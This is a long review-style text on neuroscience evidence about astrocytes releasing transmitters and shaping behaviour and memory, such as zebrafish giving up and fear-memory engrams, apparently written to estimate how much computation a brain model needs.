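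In 2014 Fujita and colleagues challenged the claim that the gene was active only in astrocytes. If some neurons also make the jamming protein, they will release less transmitter, and the effects seen in the mice may come from poor signaling by neurons. Savtchouk and Volterra cite later studies that again found the gene active only in astrocytes. Foley, McIver and Haydon (2011), in *Gliotransmission modulates baseline mechanical nociception*, had found the same in the spinal cord, but the gene could still be active in neurons in the hippocampus or cortex.

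Even in a perfectly selective dnSNARE mouse, the jamming protein could affect more than transmitter release. Cells also use SNAREs to insert new proteins into their outer membranes, so blocking them could alter an astrocyte's receptors or transporters. The tetanus toxin could do the same, although the cell has less time to change in an experiment lasting under an hour.

Abreu, Gomes and colleagues (2023), in *Astrocytes control hippocampal synaptic plasticity through the vesicular-dependent release of D-serine*, again used dnSNARE mice and found impaired hippocampal plasticity. Squires and Park note that D-serine reversed the deficits. These results agree with the single-astrocyte experiments, but they would carry more weight if they came from a different kind of mouse.

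### Looking for the machinery

Before a cell can release glutamate from vesicles, it must load them using a vesicular glutamate transporter, or VGLUT. Several groups had reported VGLUTs in astrocytes after staining tissue with antibodies, but antibodies sometimes stick to the wrong protein. *Lack of evidence for vesicular glutamate transporter expression in mouse astrocytes* reports a check for this error in cultured cells and in slices from three brain regions, which found no evidence that the astrocytes make VGLUTs. Large surveys of gene activity also failed to detect VGLUTs in astrocytes.

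Savtchouk and Volterra thought these surveys were not sensitive enough. They estimated that a working release site might need only about ten vesicles, each with about ten transporter molecules. They accepted that settling the question would require new tools, such as mice lacking VGLUTs only in astrocytes.

Five years later Volterra's group had such mice. In *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, de Ceglia, Volterra and colleagues first pooled eight datasets on gene activity in single cells from the mouse hippocampus. The astrocytes fell into nine clusters, one of which had active genes for VGLUT1 and for SNAP-25 and synaptotagmin 1, two proteins that help neurons release vesicles when calcium rises. The same cluster appeared in three human datasets.

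Stray RNA from neurons could create this pattern. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports a reanalysis that attributed an unrelated finding about astrocytes to immune cells contaminating the samples. De Ceglia and colleagues checked for contamination in their own data. Cells in the cluster showed no sign of having engulfed pieces of neurons, and the cluster also appeared in data from isolated nuclei, which exclude RNA from the rest of the cell. The team then found the same RNA in hippocampal slices, in individual astrocytes whose nuclei were clearly separate from any neuron.

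### Watching glutamate leave the cell

The team looked for direct evidence of release by giving astrocytes in the mouse dentate gyrus a protein that glows when glutamate touches the cell surface. They also added an artificial receptor that responds to a drug called CNO and raises calcium through the same chain of reactions that many natural receptors start. They blocked signaling between neurons, then gave each astrocyte six 10-millisecond puffs of CNO over two minutes.

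Nine of 24 astrocytes reliably released glutamate. The signals lasted less than a second and came repeatedly from the same small spots. The sensor lit up in all 24 cells when the team applied glutamate, so a faulty sensor does not explain why the other 15 showed no release. In separate mice with a calcium sensor, CNO raised calcium in every astrocyte tested. Calcium seems to rise in all these cells, and only some seem to have the machinery to release glutamate in response, although nobody measured both in the same cell.

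The team repeated the experiment after deleting VGLUT1 from astrocytes, and then with a drug that acts on P2Y1, a receptor that astrocytes have naturally. They also worked in the visual cortex of awake mice:

| Stimulus | Where | Astrocytes that released glutamate |
|---|---|---|
| CNO on the artificial receptor | Hippocampal slice | 9 of 24 |
| The same, with VGLUT1 deleted | Hippocampal slice | 3 of 23 or 24 (the paper gives both totals) |
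| Drug on the natural P2Y1 receptor | Hippocampal slice | 6 of 18 |
| The same, with P2Y1 deleted from astrocytes | Hippocampal slice | 0 of 20 |
| Acetylcholine | Visual cortex, awake | 3 of 11 |
| CNO on the artificial receptor | Visual cortex, awake | 3 of 8 |

The samples are small, and chance could explain the drop in the number of responding cells after VGLUT1 deletion. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 if each cell counts as independent. The three remaining responses were also smaller than normal, which strengthens the case that the deletion had an effect, and those cells may have been using a related transporter, VGLUT2. The P2Y1 comparison is much clearer, with a p-value of about 0.007, and shows that the drug acted through the astrocytes' own receptors and not on neurons.

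The team also imaged 20 astrocytes and then examined which genes were active in each. Using those genes, they correctly classified three of the four cells that released glutamate and 14 of the 16 that did not. This links the genetic cluster to the releasing cells, though four is a very small sample.

The experiments meet two of the requirements well, since the team could stimulate astrocytes alone and see glutamate appear. They are weaker on natural stimulation. P2Y1 is a natural receptor, but the experimenters chose the drug, dose and timing. Astrocytes in the visual cortex do encounter acetylcholine, but are very unlikely to encounter it at the 10 to 50 millimolar the team applied. The work in awake mice is still an advance, because a January 2023 review, *Revealing the contribution of astrocytes to glutamatergic neuronal transmission*, had described the evidence for gliotransmission as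 limited to cultures and slices.

### What changed when the astrocytes could not load glutamate

Deleting VGLUTs tests natural release better, since the astrocytes then receive whatever signals the tissue sends them. The team first deleted VGLUT1 from scattered astrocytes and compared LTP at pairs of dentate gyrus sites about 200 micrometers apart. On average, LTP was weaker at the site containing an astrocyte without VGLUT1 (p = 0.044, in 16 slices). One would expect a modest difference, because the method deleted the gene from astrocytes of every kind, and most of them probably released no glutamate anyway. But the p-value is so close to 0.05 that the experiment needs repeating.

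Mice without VGLUT1 in their astrocytes learned as well as control mice to fear a place where they had received shocks, but showed less fear than the control mice a day later. They also had more seizures after an injection of kainate, a drug that overexcites neurons. Researchers had suspected that glutamate from astrocytes starts or worsens seizures, so a protective effect was surprising.

In the substantia nigra, a region important for movement, astrocytes rely more on VGLUT2. Deleting VGLUT2 from these astrocytes increased the excitatory input to dopamine neurons. The mice had higher dopamine levels in the striatum, where those neurons send their signals, and amphetamine raised the levels more, and for longer, than in control mice.

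The team traced the change to receptors on the incoming nerve endings that reduce glutamate release. Blocking these receptors increased the excitatory currents in slices from normal mice but had no effect in slices from mice without astrocytic VGLUT2. Astrocytes therefore seemed to be releasing glutamate that restrained the synapses, although nobody had stimulated them. This may be the paper's best evidence of natural release, though it comes from slices rather than living animals.

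These results depend on the deletion sparing neurons, since a neuron that loses its VGLUTs can't signal normally. De Ceglia and colleagues checked which cells had undergone the deletion and found it selective for astrocytes. Their direct evidence is better than any earlier evidence, but all of it comes from one collaboration, whose leader has argued for gliotransmission since the 1990s.

### The response since 2023

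Outside reaction was mostly favorable. Quanta Magazine's *These Cells Spark Electricity in the Brain. They’re Not Neurons* (2023) quotes Christopher Dulla, an astrocyte researcher at Tufts University who was not involved in the work, as saying "I tend to buy it." Dmitri Rusakov of University College London, who was also not involved, called the body of evidence significant but said the field now needed a theory to put it together. He had co-authored the 2010 D-serine study.

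In *Regulated exocytosis from astrocytes*, Calì (2024) says that independent laboratories have yet to supply the final proof that astrocytes contain vesicles. Vesicles are about 50 nanometers across, so only an electron microscope can identify them with certainty. The images that best support their presence in astrocytes are in papers from 2004 and 2012 that involved the same Oslo group. In Calì's account, researchers gradually gave up the search because of failed attempts to convince skeptics, contradictory studies and weak effects in mutant mice. That left the problem "almost as a religious question", on which neither side could be persuaded.

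Recent reviews generally accept that some astrocytes release transmitters, but their agreement adds little evidence because they rely on the same 2023 paper. *Astrocyte heterogeneity in the neocortex* (2026) calls the evidence compelling but says that direct functional evidence for specialized types of astrocyte is still emerging. *Harnessing Neurogenic Potential of Glial Cell Types as an Emerging Strategy for Treating Epilepsy* (2026) also takes the seizure result from that paper.

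### How a minority of cells could explain the disagreement

Calì puts the releasing cells at 8 percent of astrocytes in the lower, or ventral, part of the hippocampus and 24 percent in the upper, or dorsal, part. A researcher who picks five astrocytes at random has about a 66 percent chance of finding no releasing cell in the ventral part and a 25 percent chance in the dorsal part, so two careful laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions. Surveys that grind up thousands of astrocytes together would also dilute the RNA of the few that make VGLUTs, perhaps enough to make it look like noise.

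Whether experimenters detect transmitter release from astrocytes also depends on which synapses they record from. Di Castro and Volterra found that glutamate from astrocytes strengthened only one of two neighboring sets of connections into the dentate gyrus, the one whose nerve endings carried a suitable NMDA receptor. An experimenter who recorded from the other set would find no effect even if a nearby astrocyte was releasing glutamate.

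This explains the conflicting results on glutamate well. It is a weaker explanation for the conflict between the two 2010 experiments, which was mainly about D-serine. Henneberger and colleagues could disrupt LTP by treating a single astrocyte, which suggests that the ability to support LTP is common among astrocytes, at least in the area they studied. The calcium that remains in mice without IP3R2 better explains the 2010 conflict.

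### The evidence for each transmitter

The best direct evidence is for glutamate. Some astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex can release it within a second of stimulation, and VGLUT1 appears to be necessary for most of the release seen in slices. Astrocytes probably release glutamate in normal life too, given the effects of losing the VGLUTs, but an independent laboratory still needs to confirm this. The human evidence is limited to gene activity, which can't show that the cells release anything.

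The evidence that D-serine affects synapses is stronger than the evidence about which cells it comes from. Synapses in the hippocampus need D-serine for LTP, and interfering with a single astrocyte can reduce the supply. Astrocytes probably release at least some of it, but neurons may make much of the rest. Goenaga and colleagues list three ways for D-serine to leave an astrocyte: in vesicles, through Best1 channels, and through hemichannels, which are unpaired halves of gap junctions.

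The case for ATP began with the dnSNARE mice and is weakened by the problems with those mice, but it also has some independent support. *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?* (2014) describes evidence that ATP arrives in separate packets, as expected if it came from vesicles. Covelo and Araque's experiment also supports the case, since the weakening of synapses by adenosine disappeared in mice without IP3R2. Experiments on adenosine in behaving animals are a separate line of evidence.

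GABA is the least settled of the four. The 2014 review mentions its release through Best1 channels as a recent observation that several laboratories still had to confirm. By 2025, *Chronic Stress and Astrocyte Dysfunction in Depression* stated as fact that GABA released this way steadily inhibits neurons. Astrocytes may also release GABA when they take up glutamate, which can make their GABA transporters run backward. The 2026 epilepsy review describes experiments by Héja and colleagues in which blocking either the glutamate or the GABA transporters broke this link. A model of that route would have to track sodium and GABA moving across the membrane, and might not need to include calcium.

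## Judging whether behavior and memory depend on astrocyte signals

Some of the best evidence that behavior depends on astrocytes comes from work on ATP and adenosine in young zebrafish. The fish's own behavior starts the signal, whereas in much of the work on gliotransmission the experimenter starts it with a drug or an electrode.

According to the review *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2 + Dynamics on Circuit Function*, a convincing experiment requires recording astrocyte calcium in an awake, behaving animal, weakening the calcium response by deleting a gene only in astrocytes, and then finding a change in the animal's neurons or behavior. An estimate of computing power also depends on whether astrocytes send one slowly changing value to a whole region or different messages to different synapses.

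### Giving up in zebrafish

When the scene around a zebrafish larva drifts, the larva swims to hold its position. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. Normally each swim made the stripes slide backward, as if the fish had moved forward. When the experimenters switched this feedback off, so that swimming no longer affected the stripes, the fish swam harder at first, then stopped for tens of seconds.

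Mu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had traced much of the circuit in 2019. Failed swims excite a group of hindbrain neurons that release noradrenaline. The noradrenaline raises calcium in radial astroglia, which are glial cells similar to mammalian astrocytes. The astroglia then excite neurons that suppress swimming. Mu and colleagues concluded that, until the fish gives up, the astroglia accumulate evidence that swimming is futile.

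The 2025 experiments identified the message from glia to neurons. Chen and colleagues gave the glia one fluorescent sensor for calcium and another for ATP outside the cell. In seven fish, both signals rose rapidly across the hindbrain during futile swimming and took tens of seconds to subside. The ATP became adenosine, which excited the neurons that suppress swimming. Interfering with each step changed how much the fish gave up:

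| Intervention | Treated and control fish | Time spent passive |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the noradrenaline receptors that raise glial calcium | 14 and 16 | Less (p = 0.0006) |
| Blocking the conversion of ATP to adenosine | 16 and 16 | Less (p = 0.0008) |
| Blocking adenosine receptors with caffeine | 16 and 15 | Less (p = 0.02) |
| Releasing extra ATP with ultraviolet light | 10 and 9 | More (p = 0.01) |

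Blocking the noradrenaline receptors had no effect on the initial burst of harder swimming, so the drug did not simply make the fish sluggish.

Drugs in the water reach neurons as well as glia, so the team bred fish whose glia carried an extra pump that pushes calcium out of the cell. These fish released less ATP during futile swims and stayed passive for less time, but otherwise behaved like their siblings. Their glia still had calcium transients in microdomains, so the change in behavior is more likely due to the absence of the large, shared rise in calcium.

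Caffeine removed only part of the activity in the swim-suppressing neurons, so another route may also activate them. When the team activated glia artificially, calcium rose over large areas, so other brain regions may have helped to stop the fish. Still, few other experiments on astrocytes follow a signal through so many steps, from an event the animal experiences to a change in its behavior.

The signal looks simple. Chen and colleagues call the glial response to noradrenaline "widespread and quite synchronized", though they note that later steps could differ between regions, for example if some have more adenosine receptors. A model might need only one running total for the hindbrain, which rises with noradrenaline, fades over tens of seconds and excites the neurons that stop the fish.

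### Being needed and carrying information

Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) describes astrocytes as a crucial layer of regulation that neuron-only brain models leave out. That may well be right, but regulation can be crucial and still require very little computation.

Suppose a model updates the fish's running total ten times per second. Each update takes two operations, multiplying the old total by a decay factor and adding the new noradrenaline input, so the model needs 20 FLOP/s. A thousand such totals, for a thousand brain regions, would take 20,000 FLOP/s, or one 500-millionth of the lowest baseline estimate. These numbers are illustrative, but they would have to be too low by a factor of many millions to matter to the estimate of the brain's computing power.

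Blocking a signal can't show how much computation it involves, because the block removes both the signal's average level and any finer pattern. If the behavior then fails, either loss could be responsible.

An animal may also fail a task because it has lost something that normally stays constant, such as its oxygen supply. A model can fix such a quantity at its normal value without recomputing it, as with steady glutamate uptake.

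A better test of whether fine detail matters would make calcium follow its natural average across a region while erasing the differences between cells and between parts of cells. If the behavior persisted, one calcium value for the region would be enough.

None of the behavioral experiments described here does this, but crude stimulation comes fairly close. Chen and colleagues also used fish whose glia responded to light, and activating the glia this way made the fish passive, much as futile swimming does. Light that excites many glia together is very unlikely to reproduce a separate signal for each synapse, so this behavior probably doesn't need one. Stopping is simple, though, and a more complex behavior might need more detailed signals.

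A simple output can also take a lot of work to produce, as when a computer runs for a week to find out whether a number is prime, then prints one word. This seems unlikely in the fish, because the main input to the glia, noradrenaline from one group of neurons, is simple too.

### Noradrenaline in other animals

Fly larvae use two substances, octopamine and tyramine, much as vertebrates use noradrenaline. Both raise calcium throughout an astrocyte. *TrpML-mediated astrocyte microdomain Ca2+ transients regulate astrocyte–tracheal interactions* reports that removing either the receptor for these substances or a calcium channel called Water witch from astrocytes alone stopped octopamine and tyramine from silencing certain dopamine neurons. The larvae also responded abnormally to smells and touch. Adenosine again seems to carry the signal to the neurons, but nobody knows whether astrocytes release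 the ATP it comes from or, if they do, how.

Because the deletions affected only astrocytes, they are stronger evidence that behavior depends on astrocyte signals than drugs added to a fish tank. They don't show that the signals carry a detailed message, since these whole-cell calcium rises are coordinated across many astrocytes. Fly astrocytes also have separate calcium transients in microdomains, but the same paper links these to the astrocytes' contacts with tracheae, the tubes that carry air through an insect's body, so a local calcium signal is not necessarily a message to a synapse.

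In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (2024), Lefton, Wu and colleagues used mice to test the long-standing assumption that noradrenaline acts on synapses through receptors on neurons. Noradrenaline normally weakens synapses. It stopped doing so when the researchers deleted noradrenaline receptors from astrocytes alone and, in separate experiments, when they silenced astrocytes in three different ways. The weakening depended on adenosine made from ATP.

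Because all four interventions had the same outcome, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment measured synapses, so it doesn't show that a mouse's behavior depends on this route. The result may also add less to a brain model than it first appears to, because a neuron-only model could already include the weakening of synapses by noradrenaline. Sending that effect through astrocytes would mainly change its timing. If all the excitatory synapses in a region weaken by a similar amount, the model can multiply each neuron's total excitatory input by one factor for the whole region.

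The same noradrenaline neurons that respond to futility in zebrafish also respond to low oxygen. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that destroying these neurons with a laser in eight fish largely eliminated the brain-wide glial response to low oxygen. In other fish, stimulating the neurons for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. The same broad signal thus appears in two quite different situations. Both experiments manipulated neurons, so they don't show that the fish needed the glial response.

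Noradrenaline can also change how astrocytes respond to other signals, which complicates the idea of a simple broadcast. Cheli and colleagues explain that one family of noradrenaline receptors starts the IP3 chain, while another produces cAMP, a different messenger that alters the size, duration and sensitivity of later calcium responses. The Transmitter's *Engrams in amygdala lean on astrocytes to solidify memories* mentions a 2014 study by Amit Agarwal and colleagues, in which noradrenaline primed astrocytes to respond to local neurons.

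A model could represent this priming by multiplying each local input by one shared value. The shared value adds almost no computation, but when it is high, the local inputs may matter, and the modeler would need to know how many to represent separately. Evidence that noradrenaline acts as a broadcast signal therefore doesn't establish that everything astrocytes do is equally coarse.

### Sleep and a steady supply of GABA

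Astrocytes can also affect memory by steadily restraining neurons' activity. Baylor College of Medicine's *Astrocytes directly regulate brain circuits involved in memory consolidation* describes a study in *Neuron* in which Sanjana Murali, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues deleted the gene Nfix from mature astrocytes throughout the mouse brain. Of the regions they checked, only the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons that helps produce the brain's rhythms during sleep, had astrocytes that were shorter and less branched than usual.

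The mice slept for roughly normal periods, but their brain rhythms during sleep changed. They also did poorly on tests of working memory, object recognition and spatial memory. They had no broad problems with movement, anxiety or the senses.

Without Nfix, the astrocytes made less of two proteins, one needed to produce GABA and the other to release it. Nearby neurons lost some of their tonic inhibition, a steady restraint that keeps their activity in a useful range. Restoring either protein partly repaired the signaling and the memory.

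That partial rescue is good evidence that GABA was responsible for at least some of the deficit. Whether disturbed sleep caused the memory problems is less clear, because the mice also lacked the gene while awake. The astrocytes' altered shape may also have caused harm unrelated to GABA.

The reported effect concerns the supply of GABA, and the experiment provides no evidence that a changing calcium signal controls that supply. If the supply is steady, a model can include it as a constant in each neuron's equation. Even if it rises and falls with sleep, a single slowly changing value for the whole region might be enough. So memory apparently depends on astrocytes in this case, but the computation they add could be close to zero.

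### Whole regions and fear memory

Most of the memory experiments use fear conditioning. A mouse or rat receives mild electric shocks in a chamber, sometimes after a cue. When it later returns to the chamber or encounters the cue, it freezes, and researchers use the time it spends freezing as a measure of memory.

Astrocyte calcium changes with this learning. In *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory* (2026), experimenters recorded calcium in the mouse amygdala through an optical fiber, which averages the light from many cells. After training, the cue raised astrocyte calcium. It had little effect if training had left out either the cue or the shock, so the signal reflected the learned connection between them. The signal rose more slowly than the neurons' calcium and lasted longer. The regional average therefore carries some information about the memory, but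 recording it can't show that the memory depends on it.

Attempts to raise or lower calcium across a whole region have given mixed results. According to *Essential Role of Astrocytes in Learning and Memory*, activating receptors in the hippocampus that release calcium from internal stores strengthened recent fear memory through D-serine, while using light to let calcium in from outside the cell weakened it through adenosine. In the amygdala, activating the same kind of receptor weakened fear memory, also through adenosine.

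*Activation of astrocytes in hippocampus decreases fear memory through adenosine A1 receptors* reports the opposite test, in which experimenters gave astrocytes in the rat hippocampus a calcium pump like the one in the zebrafish experiment. The rats learned at a normal rate and moved normally, but a day later they showed more fear of the chamber than control rats. Their fear of the cue did not change. This suggests that normal astrocyte activity limits this kind of memory.

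The timing of astrocyte activation also matters. In the subiculum, which receives much of the hippocampus's output, activating astrocytes before learning weakened memory of the chamber, but activating them during recall did not (*Subicular Astrocytes Govern Seizure‐Impaired Fear Memory*).

Some of the conflict probably comes from the artificial stimulation. If the rest of the conflict is real, one calcium value for a region won't always predict the effect on memory, because how and when the calcium rose also matter. A model might need several values for each region, perhaps one for each way of raising calcium, but that is still far fewer than one per synapse.

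### Astrocytes tied to one memory

A stronger hypothesis is that particular astrocytes belong to particular memories. Neuroscientists call a group of neurons an engram if it becomes active during learning and its later reactivation brings the memory back. They often find these groups using c-FOS, a gene that cells switch on after strong activity.

Williamson, Deneen and colleagues (2024) looked for an astrocyte version in the mouse hippocampus. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall* reports that they found c-FOS in 2 to 3 percent of astrocytes there 90 minutes after fear conditioning. A method that permanently marked cells in which c-FOS was active at some point during the experiment labeled 10 to 20 percent of astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* adds that the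 marked astrocytes had larger and longer calcium transients.

The team then gave the marked astrocytes an artificial receptor. When they used a drug to activate these cells while the mice were in a harmless chamber, the mice froze. Activating astrocytes outside the marked group did not make them freeze.

In another experiment, deleting the gene NFIA from the marked astrocytes prevented the mice from recalling the fear. But the mice could still recall it when the experimenters activated the engram neurons directly. The neurons must therefore have kept enough of the memory to produce the behavior, and the astrocytes seem to help the brain retrieve it. Sheena Josselyn, a memory researcher not involved in the study, compared the astrocytes to a pointing device that shows where the engram is.

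Yongjie Yang of Tufts University, who was also not involved in the work, raised a problem with a third experiment, in which the team deleted c-FOS itself from astrocytes and found that the mice had poorer recall. The team had deleted it before the mice learned anything, so the astrocytes may have been generally unhealthy.

In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (2025), Dewa, Nagai and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They let mice get used to the chamber for three days, then gave them three foot shocks. They gave the drug that marks active astrocytes to some mice right after the shocks and to others a day later, after those mice had returned to the chamber. The team counted marked astrocytes in 677 regions covering about 81 percent of the brain.

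Learning marked few astrocytes, but recall marked many, most of all in the amygdala. RIKEN (2025), the team's institute, reports that the astrocytes needed simultaneous input from engram neurons and noradrenaline neurons to respond. Both inputs are also present during learning, but the astrocytes made more noradrenaline receptors over the following day, which primed them to respond when the mouse remembered.

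When the team blocked the receptors' signals in these astrocytes, the mice froze less during recall. Giving all amygdala astrocytes extra receptors did not change how much mice froze in the original chamber after a strong shock, but these mice also froze in places where they had not been shocked, as if the memory had become too general. After a weak shock, mice with extra receptors froze more on the second day of recall.

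The two laboratories disagree about the hippocampus, where Dewa and colleagues found very little astrocyte c-FOS after learning. They suspected that Deneen's mice were responding to an unfamiliar chamber. When they put their own mice in a new environment just before the shocks, hippocampal astrocytes did switch on c-FOS. Deneen disputes this explanation and points out that his laboratory used a different labeling method. The novelty test supports Nagai's explanation, but it doesn't explain why activating Deneen's marked astrocytes made mice freeze when activating other astrocytes did not.

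Marta Navarrete's laboratory has found a similar effect in reward learning, according to *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026). Her team marked astrocytes in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, while mice learned to link a flash of light with sugar water. Reactivating the marked cells strengthened a mouse's preference for the dispenser it already favored. Silencing them made the mice divide their visits more evenly between the two dispensers. Navarrete considers such astrocytes both necessary and sufficient for memory.

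Despite his own results, Nagai thinks it is too early to call astrocytes part of the engram. Destroying the neurons recruited during fear learning can erase a memory, and nobody has shown as clear an effect with astrocytes. Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal suspects that in some experiments, apparent effects on memory are actually effects on emotion. When his group reduced the receptors for adrenaline-like stress signals on amygdala astrocytes, mice walked to the edge of a raised platform and peered over. A mouse that freezes less may remember just as well but be less afraid. Navarrete's reward experiment partly addresses this objection, but reward also involves emotion.

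To separate the effect of astrocytes on recall from that of neurons, an experimenter would have to activate the marked astrocytes while silencing the engram neurons, then test recall. Murphy-Royal expects that the mouse would not freeze, because the neurons drive freezing. He is probably right. But if recall in a normal brain depends on astrocytes, a model may have to include them in its computing budget even if neurons store every detail of the memory.

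A model of the astrocytes' role in memory might not need much detail. It can represent which astrocytes belong to a memory's group with one yes-or-no label per cell. It could represent the priming that Dewa and colleagues describe with one slowly changing number per cell, for its noradrenaline receptors, and a multiplication to combine the two inputs. The drug that made Deneen's mice freeze can't have recreated fine timing or separate messages to thousands of synapses, so a crude signal was enough to produce freezing, although the choice of cells mattered. But freezing is a coarse measure, because a mouse could freeze without recalling the details of what happened.

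### Ordered calcium peaks

In *A hippocampal astrocytic sequence emerges during learning and memory*, Senne, Suthard and colleagues at Boston University (2024) present evidence that timing differs between astrocytes. They used a small microscope above the hippocampus to follow hundreds of its astrocytes in seven freely moving mice. Each mouse received four two-second shocks, a minute apart. The next day, four mice returned to the chamber where they had been shocked and three went to a new one.

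After a shock, astrocytes reached their calcium peaks at different times. Half of the peaks came within 4.7 seconds and 90 percent within 16.4 seconds. The order was similar from one shock to the next. Cells that peaked later also had broader peaks, so the sequence became less precise as it went on. Time cells, which are neurons that fire one after another and may help the hippocampus keep track of time, behave similarly.

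On the second day there were no shocks to mark the start of a sequence, so the team looked for moments when the astrocytes' total activity was unusually high. These occurred in both chambers, but the cells peaked in a consistent order only in the chamber where the mice had received shocks (p = 0.0028 for the difference). The two groups had only four and three mice, so that p-value depends heavily on the test's assumptions. A test based only on ranking the mice could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.057.

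The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026 used 14 mice. Hunterton (2026), in *Your brain's support cells keep their own time*, reports that this version again found ordered sequences in the feared chamber and none in the new one. Oddly, the mice froze slightly less during a sequence. The sequences tended to occur when a mouse was switching behaviors.

Nobody blocked the sequences, so there is no evidence yet that memory depends on them. They also may not represent time. If a burst of arousal reached all the astrocytes at once and some always responded more slowly than others, their peaks would come in the same order every time, even if the astrocytes weren't tracking time. The disorder in the new chamber counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because something else may have caused the bursts of activity there.

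If the sequences do matter, one value for the whole region is too coarse, and a model needs at least one value for each astrocyte. It might still need little arithmetic if it stored a delay for each cell and started the whole sequence from a shared trigger. We can't tell from these recordings whether it would need several values within each astrocyte, because the microscope picked up large, slow events in the cell bodies and missed the fine branches beside the synapses, where any separate signals would have to be.

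## Choosing the resolution in time and space

The ordered calcium peaks in the hippocampus occur over several seconds, so a model could follow them by updating each astrocyte about once a second. Other astrocyte signals are much faster and occupy only a tiny part of one cell. To include them, a model would have to update more often and divide each astrocyte into many more compartments, each with its own calcium value.

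### How fast astrocyte signals are

Neuroscientists who call astrocytes slow can mean that the cells' signals start long after the events that cause them, last a long time, or happen rarely. Delay, duration and frequency need separate figures because a rare or delayed signal can still change quickly once it starts, and the speed of that change largely determines the update rate.

Lines and colleagues stimulated the paws of anesthetized mice and found that calcium began to rise in the astrocytes' branches an average of 11.1 seconds after the stimulus started, and in the cell bodies after 13.2 seconds. The rise took 5.7 seconds in the branches and 3.5 seconds in the cell bodies, and the fall took between 4 and 5 seconds in both.

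Stobart, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Circuit Activity Evokes Rapid Astrocyte Calcium Signals on a Similar Timescale*, found a delay roughly 100 times shorter. They moved the whiskers of awake mice while imaging neurons and astrocytes together. Calcium rose in astrocyte processes about 120 milliseconds after the neurons responded, and just as quickly in endfeet, the parts of an astrocyte that wrap around blood vessels.

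Anesthesia probably explains some of the difference, and the way researchers analyze the images may explain more of it. *Rapid stimulus-evoked astrocyte Ca2+ elevations and hemodynamic responses in mouse somatosensory cortex* (2013) reports fast, brief responses in a large proportion of cortical astrocytes. The researchers found them with an analysis designed to bring out weak signals. A small, fast response could easily go unnoticed beside a large, slow one in the same cell, so both kinds are probably real.

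It is unclear whether the fast responses matter to behavior. ZNZ News' *Fast signaling stars of the brain* reports that they continued when Stobart's team blocked acetylcholine, serotonin and noradrenaline, and in mice without IP3R2, the channel behind most large calcium rises. This suggests that nearby synapses trigger them, but the team could not identify the mechanism, which makes it hard to block the fast responses alone and see what an animal loses. In the 2013 experiments, they came just before nearby blood vessels widened, so they may partly serve to control blood flow, which a model of the brain's cognitive performance might not need in much detail.

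Some astrocyte responses may track activity at a single synapse. In *Astrocytes are endogenous regulators of basal transmission at central synapses*, Panatier and colleagues (2011) stimulated single synapses in the hippocampus and detected responses in separate compartments along the astrocytes' processes. The responses involved mGluR5, which is scarce in adult astrocytes, so the result may hold only for young animals.

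AI Impacts estimates that nerve impulses travel about a million times faster than calcium waves. Its *Glial Signaling* cites 1998 experiments in which mechanically stimulating glia in rat retinas set off waves that moved at 13.8 micrometers per second, or 23.1 in isolated retinas bathed in extra glutamate and ATP. The largest waves were about 400 micrometers across. Waves may be faster in people than in mice. *Human astrocytes* (Vasile, Dossi and Rouach, 2017) describes measurements of 43.4 micrometers per second in slices of human brain, compared with 8.6 in mouse slices, though the human tissue came from surgical patients with various brain diseases.

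How often astrocytes signal depends on where they are and what the brain is doing. Takata and Hirase found nearly twice as much spontaneous activity in the cortex's outermost layer as in the two layers below (*Cortical Layer 1 and Layer 2/3 Astrocytes Exhibit Distinct Calcium Dynamics*, 2008). *Astrocytes in Neural Circuits* notes that, within a cell, local transients in the processes are much more frequent than those in the cell body. It is reasonable to assume that whole-cell transients last 1 to 20 seconds and occur 0.5 to 4 times per minute, but these are working ranges and don't come from any one experiment.

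| Property | Signal | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Fast local responses, awake mice | About 120 ms after the neurons |
| Delay | Branches and cell bodies, anesthetized mice | 11.1 s and 13.2 s after the stimulus began |
| Duration | The same branches and cell bodies | About 10 s and 8 s, adding rise and fall |
| Duration | Whole-cell transients in general | 1 to 20 s (assumed) |
| Frequency | Whole-cell transients in general | 0.5 to 4 per minute (assumed) |
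| Speed | Waves in rat retina | 13.8 to 23.1 µm/s |
| Speed | Waves in mouse and human brain slices | 8.6 and 43.4 µm/s |

### From speed to update rate

A rule from signal processing, known as the sampling theorem, sets a minimum update rate. A model needs at least two updates per cycle of the fastest change that matters:

Minimum updates per second = 2 ÷ length of the shortest cycle in seconds

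If calcium rises and falls once per second and the model also calculates it once per second, every update falls at the same point in the cycle, and calcium appears never to change. Two updates per second is the minimum, because they can capture both the peak and the trough. But they could also fall halfway between peak and trough each time, so modelers usually use several times more.

In the cell-body responses that Lines and colleagues measured, the fastest part is the 3.5-second rise. If that rise is half a cycle, the whole cycle lasts 7 seconds and the minimum is about 0.3 updates per second. One update per second is about three times that minimum and would also roughly preserve the order in which parts of the cell become active. Lines and colleagues found that the average time between the responses of two active parts was 2.1 seconds during a whole-cell rise and 9.4 seconds when the cell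 body stayed inactive.

The shortest whole-cell transients last about 1 second, so they need at least 2 updates per second, and 10 per second leaves a good margin. A similar rate suits calcium waves, which travel at 43.4 micrometers per second in human astrocytes. At 10 updates per second, a wave advances by one 4.3-micrometer-wide compartment per update. Smaller compartments would need more frequent updates to follow the same wave.

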